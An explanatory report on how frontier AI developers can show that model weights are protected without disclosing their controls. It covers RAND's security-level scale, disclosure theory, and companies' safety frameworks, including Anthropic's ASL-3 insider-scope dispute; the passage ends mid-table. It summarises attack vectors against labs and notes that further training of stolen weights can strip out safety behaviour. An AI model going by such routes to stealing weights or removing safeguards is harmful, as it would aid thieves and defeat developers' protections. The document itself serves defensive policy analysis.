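# How AI developers can show that model weights are well protected without revealing the protections

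## Model weights, the attackers who want them, and the scales used to describe security

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, computers adjust these numbers a little at a time until the model does well on a huge body of text and other data. Running the model means using the numbers to compute an output from an input, so anyone with a copy can run it without the company that trained it.

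Frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the current highest capability, often keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Customers, governments and others would like to know whether thieves could steal the weights. A developer could answer in full by listing every security measure (or control) it uses, including who may copy the files, how guards check visitors and what software monitors the network, but thieves would read that list too. The alternative is aggregate disclosure, in which the developer publishes an overall result about security, such as a level, an audit opinion or a test outcome, and withholds the measures behind it. Readers need to know the scale to understand a level, and the scale in common use comes from a 2024 study of who might steal weights and how.

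### Why one theft is enough

A model's weights are the product of its training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which the study estimates costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

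*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of these away. Weights are harder to leak because they are stored in files, which run to terabytes for frontier models. Moving one terabyte through a connection capped at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days, during which the defender might notice the transfer.

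A developer cannot recall or disable a leaked copy of its model weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, and whoever has the file can duplicate it at will. Nevo and colleagues counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cite press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

A thief who steals the weights can also escape the developer's safeguards on use. Some of these work only while the model runs on the developer's own servers, such as filters that screen requests, logs that staff can review, and the power to close an account. Others are trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon, and more training can remove them. There is evidence of this from models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. In a paper summarised in Help Net Security's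 *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA say that anyone holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that further training can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact. The same is technically possible with a stolen copy.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who says foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. The post *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that theft of current models could speed up cyberattacks or contribute to new pandemics. This judgement depends on how capable one thinks the models are.

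### RAND's scale, step by step

The 2024 study first identifies potential attackers, then the attacks they could carry out, and then the defences against those attacks. It draws on interviews with 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind an operation, and matches a security level (SL) to each class.

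| Attacker class | Comparable operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access and far fewer resources | SL3 |
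| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

OC3 groups insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar level of investment. They are otherwise an odd pairing, since a disgruntled senior researcher has no team and little money but already works inside the building.

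They next listed 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. The list starts with ordinary things like unpatched software and stolen passwords and goes on through bribery, compromised suppliers and electronic eavesdropping to armed break-ins and military takeover. For most vectors they found real attacks that had used the method. With the experts' help they then scored each vector for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 for 20–40 percent, 3 for 40–60 percent, 4 for 60–80 percent, and 5 for more than 80 percent. Six of the 38 rows give an idea of the spread:

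| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw that the vendor has fixed but the company has not yet updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a flaw unknown to the vendor (a "zero-day") | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent in a job at the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
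| Reaching into a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Across the full table, amateurs get the lowest score on 28 of the 38 attack vectors, while a top-priority state operation gets the highest score on 20.

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defences, so a 5 does not mean that a spy agency has an 80 percent chance against a well-defended laboratory. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps are needed to reach them. Each score also covers only a single operation. Ten independent attempts with a 20 percent chance each would succeed at least once about 89 percent of the time, and Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The scores are expert judgements, most of them not backed by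 measurement. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the vectors, and they agreed far more about criminals than about states. The study also gives inconsistent counts of the vectors that only states can use, with about a dozen in its summary, eight in its main text, and nine when the rows of its table are counted.

The authors first assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the attack vector it counters. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Planting an employee first passes that threshold at OC4, so defences against it start at SL4. The authors then adjusted the lists in several rounds with the experts.

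The resulting benchmarks (RAND, 2024) are cumulative. At SL2, the developer keeps weights on servers and off employees' own machines. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and an elite outside team, given access to the system's design and code, tries to break in. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights, except those in production use, are kept on a network with no outside connection. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

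"SL3" can mean two things. By definition it is an outcome, that the system "can likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders. In practice, people check whether the system meets every benchmark on the list, which is only evidence of that outcome. The gap between the two is wider at higher levels. SL5 is defined more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 measures were enough against all attackers, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and an auditor who wanted to certify a company against them in 2024 would have had to supply many of the requirements.

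### From guideline to checklist

For one level, much of that detail now exists. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and expects that a company can put them in place step by step within six to twelve months. An examiner can now mark each control as present or absent and compare results with a second examiner. It is still a matter of judgement whether a company with all 262 controls would stop a determined syndicate. A company claiming SL3 also needs to say which edition it used, because the 2024 benchmark had a different list.

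Attackers' capabilities also change. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models themselves to make adversaries with fewer resources more capable. If a small gang with a good model can do what previously took a syndicate, a company's security level can fall even if it keeps every control in place.

Work on SL5, the top of the scale, is at an earlier stage. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together engineers from frontier laboratories, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The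 draft is an overlay on the same NIST catalogue, so it lists what SL5 adds or changes and leaves the rest to existing standards.

Many requirements in version 0.1 of the SL5 draft are concrete enough to inspect. Systems with direct access to the weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside a network that has no external connection, and only signed code may run there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is supposed to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Links between sites need two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker even with double encryption. They also note that SL5 needs many controls beyond those in the draft, so a developer could hardly earn an SL5 verdict by meeting version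 0.1 alone. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers only the design of SL5 facilities that run trained models and do no training, and accepts limited connectivity and fixed software as trade-offs.

### One claim at four degrees of detail

Suppose that an invented developer, Larkspur AI, wants to describe how it protects its newest model. It has at least four options:

- "We take security seriously."
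- "We protect our model weights at SL3."
- "Auditor X confirmed on date Y that we meet SL3 within scope Z."
- The full control list, with every measure, its settings and the people responsible for it.

No later event could show the first sentence to be false, so an outsider learns nothing from it. By writing "SL3", Larkspur commits to the claim that a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee would probably fail to steal the weights, and anyone can look up which controls that claim assumes. But the reader still has only Larkspur's word for it and doesn't know which systems the claim covers.

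The audited version supplies those missing details, and the scope is the most important one to check. Nevo and colleagues distinguish five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. An audit of the public service alone would miss a second copy that a researcher keeps on a weaker system. Additional, less secure copies are one of the 38 attack vectors, and both classes of state attacker score a 5 on it. The date matters because an auditor's finding describes the system on the day of the examination, and engineers keep changing it.

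An expert could use the full list to check Larkspur's reasoning line by line, but a thief could also use it to look for missing protections. RAND accepts that companies have security information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". Aggregate disclosure includes both a security level stated on its own and one that has been audited.

### How secure, and how sure

A bare claim of "SL3" and an audited one state the same security level, but they give the reader different grounds for believing it. How secure a developer is and how sure anyone can be of that are separate questions. The second concerns assurance, which means justified confidence that a security claim is true, together with the work that produces that confidence.

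A single number cannot express both how secure a company is and how confident others can be in that assessment. An auditor may work inside a company for months and establish beyond much doubt that it is at SL2, a mediocre level of security. Another company may have SL4 defences that no outsider has ever examined. A separate proposed scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), grades only the confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves.

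News coverage tends not to separate a developer's security level from the evidence for it. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The newspaper cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, but Reuters could not verify the report. Daily Sabah's account names neither the assessors nor the systems they examined, so readers get a fairly precise level with almost no evidence to judge it by.

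### Who needs to learn what

Customers have the narrowest interest. A bank that builds a service on Larkspur's model wants to know whether the audit covered the systems the bank relies on and whether the finding is recent. If the bank runs the model on its own premises, it also holds a copy of the weights, so their protection depends partly on the bank's own security.

Rival developers need a way to compare each other's security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes an incentive problem in which each additional layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while the benefits spread across society. The measures at SL4 and SL5 can also slow research. A company that accepts the expense and delay will want evidence that its competitors do too, judged against the same list of measures and over the same scope. But RAND's third attacker class includes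 industrial espionage, so it is especially important to keep the details from competitors.

Governments need the most detail, passed on in confidence, because some of them may have to supply part of the defence. *AI Security Priorities* treats counterintelligence support and isolated facilities at secure locations as beyond what private firms can provide for SL5. An official who knows only that a company is "at SL3" cannot tell whether it lacks staff vetting, hardware or a building.

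Members of the public cannot assess 262 controls and have little reason to try. They can use the result of an assessment, the name of whoever vouches for it, and a statement of what the model could do in the wrong hands. RAND's levels describe which attackers a system would probably stop, but not what the model could do or which attackers it should be protected from. SL3 may be ample for a model that writes marketing copy, but a foreign intelligence service could probably still steal the weights, which is a more serious risk if the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

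## Theory: when publishing security information helps defenders and when it helps attackers

Cryptography has an old rule about what a defender can safely reveal. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy, so that its capture by the enemy does no harm. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and usually say that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

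If Kerckhoffs's principle applied to companies as well as ciphers, a frontier developer could publish its full list of security controls, keep only its passwords secret, and would not need security levels or audit opinions.

### Ciphers and companies

A key is a short random number. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so an opponent who knows the method still has nearly all the work left to do. If a key leaks, its owner can make a new one in seconds. The method is much harder to replace once it runs on millions of devices, any of which a spy can buy and take apart. It therefore makes sense to keep only the key secret. Publishing the method also lets outsiders test it for free. The American law professor Peter Swire noted in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) that cryptographers trust the RSA cipher largely because it has withstood years of attack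 by people who know how it works.

Larkspur AI, the invented developer from the previous section, relies partly on keeping hundreds of facts from thieves, such as which server still lacks an update, when the guards change over, which engineer can approve a copy of the weights, and how much traffic sets off an alarm. It has no single secret like a cryptographic key. Staff can change some of these facts in an afternoon, but replacing a building or a supplier may take years. Nobody has tested these protections as a whole against opponents who know all of them, as cryptographers have done with RSA.

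Kerckhoffs was also advising designers, and his rule doesn't require anyone to publish. Larkspur's engineers can keep the control list secret and still plan as if thieves had read it, which is prudent because employees talk and documents leak. Governments often don't publish the ciphers they use for classified material, even though those ciphers may be as strong as the public ones.

### Swire's model

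In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, a 2004 post to a security mailing list, Swire asked "how generalizable" Kerckhoffs's assumption is. His main answer, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), uses two variables: how much disclosure helps attackers, by alerting them to weaknesses they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or making more of them aware of the problem. Rating each variable as low or high gives four cases.

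| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: publish |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh the two, and share selectively |

How much attackers gain from published security information depends largely on how often they can try an attack. In his 2001 draft, Swire imagines a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who has never heard of it falls in, but anyone who survives can warn others. The defender can restore the surprise by moving the pit. People who attack computers can often try thousands of times using few resources, learn from each failure and post the lessons online. Secrecy then helps a defender little. It helps more when each attempt takes substantial resources or is likely to be the only one.

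Surveillance is an exception. A burglar can walk past a hidden camera ten times without learning anything about it, so Swire sees a case for keeping intrusion detection secret even when attacks are frequent and easy.

Swire concludes that publishing security information helps defenders most when many outside parties rely on the same defence, there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to fix a flaw. An army benefits less from publishing because its commanders know who their own people are and can give them orders.

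The model can be used to sort cases but not to measure them. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls it "semi-mathematical" because its variables take ranks rather than numbers. Barry Fitzgerald, in a message reproduced with Swire's post, objected that advocates of open software claim a right to inspect programs distributed to them, but have never asked for the details of a company's private network. If he is right, the slogan "no security through obscurity" lends little support to a demand for Larkspur's control list.

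### A control list, a level and a test result

Larkspur's full control list mostly belongs in the military case. There are only a few frontier developers, so Larkspur can share a useful defence with the others in confidence. They can already learn good practice from RAND's published controls, so publishing Larkspur's list would mainly reveal which controls it lacks, information most useful to a thief.

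Publishing some items on the list would do more harm than publishing others, though. A thief who knows about a physical limit on outgoing data still has to wait days for the file, so Larkspur loses little by mentioning it. It would lose a good deal by publishing the rules its software uses to spot suspicious copying. Dave Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected to Swire that attackers can run a program as often as they like. Larkspur gains little by hiding how a commercial firewall works, because attackers can buy one and practise on it at home. Aitel's objection doesn't apply to Larkspur's network as a whole, since nobody can buy that.

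Publishing only the overall security level, such as "SL3", is much safer because it does not tell a thief which weakness to exploit. It also benefits outsiders by giving the developer a reason to maintain that level, a benefit Swire discusses under accountability. By his two measures, help to attackers and help to defenders, publishing a level is therefore close to the open-source case. But his measure of help to attackers concerns how to break in, and a level may also help them decide whom to attack.

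Whether publishing a test result helps attackers depends on how detailed it is and when it is published. A thief learns no way in from "An outside team spent six weeks and did not reach the weights," but one who reads "The team came in through a payroll supplier" could use that route at least until Larkspur closes it. Swire reports that security professionals often have time to prepare a fix before announcing a flaw, because knowledge spreads among attackers more slowly than one might expect, and many of them follow scripts they don't understand.

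There is a similar dispute over whether defenders should publish the real attacks they detect. A post on Shostack + Friends Blog (2013) favours publishing them to deter attackers, provided that the defender keeps a random 20–50 percent secret and delays the rest until some time after the clean-up. The opposing argument, also made on Shostack + Friends Blog, is that silence leaves intruders unsure which of the machines they broke into they still control. This objection is weaker against publishing a commissioned test, because thieves learn from it how the hired testers fared but nothing about their own access.

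### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms-control negotiators face a related problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model two states, one of which might secretly build weapons while the other monitors it. (The article's print version is dated 2020.) Monitors must see enough to deter cheating, but the facts that prove compliance may also show them how to attack. The state that might arm has no reason to cheat in secret if

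δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here τ is the chance that monitors catch a secret weapons programme that has not yet succeeded, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period, and k is its cost. S is the surplus that a deal creates, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward and withdraw as a punishment. W − V is how much better off the cheating state is if armed than if punished, and δ discounts future payoffs. A higher τ increases the left-hand side, so cheating becomes unattractive at some minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

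The security requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring. As monitors see more, the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict improve, until it would rather exploit what it knows than keep the deal. If the minimum level of monitoring the deal needs is above this maximum, no level will satisfy both states. If monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, the two states could always make a deal without perfect monitoring.

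The severity of the trade-off depends on what other secrets are "colocated" with the thing under inspection. Inspectors visit a few large plants to verify a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, but they might have to search many military bases to verify a ban on turning existing material into bombs. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared exposing its weaknesses.

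For a developer the overlap is almost complete. Inspectors counting missiles see the layout of the base only incidentally, but anyone checking a claim of SL3 has to examine the defences themselves. The developer is better off than a state under arms control, whose monitor is also its potential attacker. Larkspur's customers do not want to steal its weights, and the danger comes from thieves reading the same publication. Larkspur can therefore show the details to a few trusted people who publish only their conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for audits, with summaries or redacted reports for the public and full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. For the statements they can cover, zero-knowledge proofs could avoid even that limited exposure, because they reveal nothing except that a statement is true.

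### Whom to attack

Suppose one developer has weak security and another has strong security, and stolen weights from either are worth 50 to an attacker. Breaching the weak developer costs 20 and breaching the strong one costs 60. An attacker who cannot tell them apart expects a breach to cost 40 on average, which is less than the weights are worth, and so attacks both. If both developers publish their true security levels, the attacker attacks only the weak one, because it would lose 10 by breaching the strong one.

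Publication has deterred one of the two thefts, but it has also raised the attacker's profit from 20 (spending 80 to steal weights worth 100) to 30 (spending 20 to steal weights worth 50). Without publication, the attacker would have continued even after discovering partway through that the strong developer was well protected, because after spending 20 without success, it would have needed to spend only 40 more to gain 50.

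The result depends on how much the weights are worth:

| Value of the theft | Targets when levels are secret | Targets when levels are public |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Neither | Neither |
| 20 to 40 | Neither | The weak developer |
| 40 to 60 | Both | The weak developer |
| Above 60 | Both | Both |

When the weights are worth between 20 and 40 to the attacker, publishing causes a theft that secrecy would have prevented. The same can happen at a value of 50 if weak developers are rare. If one developer in five is weak, the average cost of an attack is 52, so the attacker leaves all five alone until the published security levels show which one is worth attacking. At this value and these costs, publishing reduces theft only if more than a quarter of developers are weak.

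The example so far assumes that the attacker can strike every target worth attacking. Suppose instead that it has one team and time for only one operation. If protection levels are secret, each of the two developers faces a 50 percent risk. If they are public, the strong developer's risk falls to zero and the weak one's rises to 100 percent. Publication therefore shifts the attack to the weak developer without changing the number of thefts. This gives the weak developer a good reason to say nothing, but also a good reason to improve. If it raised the cost of a breach from 20 to just over 50, and showed that it had done so, it would be unprofitable to attack as well.

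RAND's security levels are defined by the class of attacker they protect against. Publishing a rating of "SL3" may therefore deter a criminal syndicate but encourage a foreign intelligence service, which learns that it would probably succeed.

Whether a developer shares information about attacks can also affect whether it is worth attacking. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* describes a paper in which the Harvard computer scientists Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith argue that attackers will avoid companies known to share such information. An attacker who has spent time or money finding a flaw in common software wants to reuse it elsewhere, and loses that chance if the victim warns everyone. In the example, if reusing a flaw is worth 15 to the attacker, breaching a developer that always warns others effectively costs 55 instead of 40, and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

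### When silence counts as an answer

A developer with weak security may not be able to hide it by staying silent. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why, for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but cannot lie about it. Suppose four developers are at security levels SL1, SL2, SL3 and SL4, and customers treat the levels as numbers. If all four are silent, customers assume the average, 2.5. The SL4 developer gains by publishing its level, which lowers the average of the silent developers to 2. The SL3 developer then gains by publishing, which lowers the average to 1.5, and then the SL2 developer does the same. Only the SL1 developer is still silent, so customers can infer its level.

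The chain stops early if publishing has large enough drawbacks. If an audit and the extra attention from thieves are as bad for a developer as losing 0.75 of a level, the SL4 and SL3 developers still publish. The SL2 developer stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 1.25, less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent alongside the SL1 developer. If the drawbacks equal 1.6 levels, even the SL4 developer stays silent, and customers can infer nothing from anyone's silence.

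The inference also fails if customers do not know the scale, or if a silent developer may never have had an assessment. It fails if a developer can lie, because customers then discount the published levels too. A developer may also stay silent for commercial reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats these separately from security reasons.

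Iraq before the 2003 war shows the harm that can come from inferring too much from secrecy. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes continued. They had expected to find little direct evidence because Iraq was skilled at concealment.

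Larkspur's refusal to publish its control list is poor evidence of weakness, because a well-protected developer would refuse too. Its refusal to state even its security level is stronger evidence, because stating a level would reveal much less. But a developer just below the level its rivals have announced may stay silent for fear of attracting thieves, so this refusal is still ambiguous.

### Why a certifier may prefer a pass mark

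A certifier may prefer to issue a simple pass, even though finer grades would seem to serve readers better. Alessandro Lizzeri gave one reason in a 1999 model of a monopoly certifier that charges sellers a fee.

In a simple example, five developers' security is worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to customers. If the certifier publishes exact scores and charges every developer it certifies the same fee, it can earn at most 112.5, by charging the best three 37.5 each. The developer worth 50 will pay no more than that, because if it had no certificate, customers would group it with the two worst and value it at their average, 12.5. If the certifier instead gives all five the same plain certificate, customers value a certified developer at the average, 50, and assume that one without a certificate is worth 0. Each developer will then pay up to 50, so the certifier can earn 250 even though customers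 learn nothing from the certificate. If customers would refuse to deal with the worst developers at any price, a certifier in Lizzeri's model screens those out and reveals only that the others meet a minimum standard. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal more.

A pass mark can also have a security benefit, which is not part of Lizzeri's argument. Suppose again that a theft is worth 50, and that two developers pass, one that costs 45 to breach and one that costs 75. An attacker who knows only that both passed expects to pay 60 and attacks neither, whereas an attacker who saw exact grades would attack the one that costs 45. This protection fails if more than five in six of the developers that pass are at 45, because the average cost then falls below 50 and the attacker goes after them all. A plain pass makes that more likely over time, because a developer that improves from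 45 to 75 cannot use it to show the improvement.

### Attackers who already know

These examples treat every theft as equally valuable, but the best-protected developer may also have the most valuable model. If its weights were worth 90, a cost of 60 would not deter attackers. The examples also assume that published levels are true. If nothing stops a weak developer from claiming SL4, attackers will ignore all such claims and go back to assuming average protection. Real attackers may also misjudge their costs or attack for reasons other than profit.

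The largest omission is that some attackers already know the defences. A dishonest employee can observe them, and an intelligence service may have an agent inside the company. Swire writes that a defender facing a determined and capable enemy should assume the enemy knows every flaw the defender knows. Such an attacker, for whom the weights are worth 50, picks the weak developer whether or not anyone publishes a level, so publication neither deters nor helps it. Customers and officials still learn something from publication because they have no inside source.

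## What developers say about their security, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have each published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company looks for in its models and the protections it will add when it finds them. All six frameworks cover theft of weights, but in different terms.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, it recommended SL2 for a model that could give people with modest resources serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These are targets, so a reader cannot tell from them which level the company has reached.

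Microsoft promised in February 2025 to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Meta's framework from the same month limits access to a high-risk model to a core research team and adds unspecified protections against hacking. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists kinds of security control without naming a class of attacker. OpenAI's June 2024 post about its research systems had given more detail, including approval by more than one person for access to stored weights, limits on where network traffic could go, and a test break-in by an unnamed consultancy. xAI made the most direct claim, writing in August 2025 that its defences were already good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

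| Developer | Level or attackers | Measures named | Outside confirmation | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025–2026) | Most non-state attackers, but not insiders with access to systems that process weights | Ten in some detail, out of more than 100 | Certificates, and auditors it does not name | Most controls, and caveats on six of the ten |
| OpenAI (2024–2025) | No class named | Approval by several people, network limits | Test by an unnamed consultancy | The test's findings |
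| Google DeepMind (2025) | SL2 to SL4, as targets | Few | No auditor named | The level reached |
| Meta (2025) | No class named | Access for a core team only | No auditor named | The other protections |
| Microsoft (2025) | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Restricted access, layered defences | Outside testers "where appropriate" | Test results |
| xAI (2025) | Motivated non-state attackers | Few | No auditor named | The basis for the claim |

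Developers revise these documents often, so each row describes a company only at the dates shown. This evidence is not enough to rank the six companies. Anthropic and xAI both claim protection against non-state attackers, but the same wording can cover different levels of protection. Anthropic's publications since 2023 show how much such a claim can leave out.

### A promised list and a partial one

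Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL), which rise with a model's capabilities. Anthropic said then that it would publish a fuller list of its security measures for ASL-2, the level that applied to its models at the time. According to Zach Stein-Perlman, who scored developers' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, Anthropic never published that list.

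A partial list for the next level came in May 2025, when the company launched its model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but could not rule it out. The security half of the standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company mentions more than 100 new controls and describes four at some length:

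- Limits on outgoing data (egress bandwidth controls) slow any transfer out of the systems that hold the weights, and security software can block unusual traffic.
- Two-party control applies to any employee who needs access to the weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission then expires by itself.
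- Software allowlisting stops staff computers from running programs that Anthropic has not approved.
- Change management requires extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for changes to the most sensitive code. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes.

The descriptions are useful partly because developers admit weaknesses in them. Anthropic calls its limits on outgoing data preliminary, and says it expects "over time" to make them tight enough that an intruder would find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed. A reader who saw only the words "egress bandwidth controls" in a list would probably assume the controls already worked that well. Anthropic also says it is still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but doesn't say how many there are or which controls they affect.

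It mentions other measures only briefly, such as honeypots, which are decoy systems that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. This fits Swire's reasoning about surveillance. Thieves learn little from hearing that a company has honeypots, because any large company might have some, but a list of the decoys would make the honeypots useless.

The standard anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security, and Anthropic reports 5.2 percent in "security and security-adjacent roles". That is 52 of every thousand employees, and the share would fall below 5 percent if three of those 52 should not have counted as security-adjacent. Nobody outside the company can go through the job descriptions to check.

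Anthropic says that third-party auditors examined its initial design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements, but it doesn't name the auditors or describe the improvements. It also lists several general security certificates. Outsiders can confirm that these exist, but a certificate for a company's security management is little evidence of whether a gang could copy the model weights.

### Who counts as an insider

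Anthropic's launch announcement described ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The policy's scope is narrower. It covers politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

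On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders". These are insiders, whatever their level of skill, who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Basic insiders have no standing access and cannot request temporary access.

This makes ASL-3 weaker on one point than RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers theft by employees with sensitive access. Anthropic's definition leaves out theft by the engineers best placed to steal the weights, including everyone who can file a request under two-party control, so Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against them. Two-party control may still stop some of these engineers, and it also protects against a thief who has taken over one employee's account.

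Six months later the same wording led to a public dispute on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. His reasoning in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) goes in steps:

1. The policy covers corporate espionage teams, and makes no exception for those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
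2. These companies run Claude for customers, so copies of the weights sit in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. An espionage team with the backing of a senior executive could get physical access to those machines, and could alter the access logs or redirect traffic to a different machine.
4. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty.
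5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against a group that its policy covers.

Habryka thought the exception for about ten highly capable groups did not apply, because the theft would need no new attack technique and because a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic recommends protections for machines that run models, and wrote that most of these protections are not standard practice in data centres. He thought the companies were unlikely to attempt a theft. He put the chance that at least one of them had a capable espionage team at about 50 percent, and the chance that any would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. He cared mainly about whether the policy meant what it appeared to mean.

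Two people from Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss specific partners. His account is consistent with the May 2025 report, which requires partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval and protection against insiders. Neither the reply nor the report gives outsiders a way to check whether a given data centre complies.

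Holden Karnofsky instead argued that the May change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He said "insiders" could include people at partner companies, citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected.

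Karnofsky then said he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems that process them. Someone who can walk up to a server in a data centre has access to such a system but usually isn't authorised to access the weights, so on his reading most data-centre staff are back in scope.

| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | Cloud company's staff with physical access but no authorisation | What Anthropic would have to show about them |
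|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic employee with access | In scope | That they could not take the weights |
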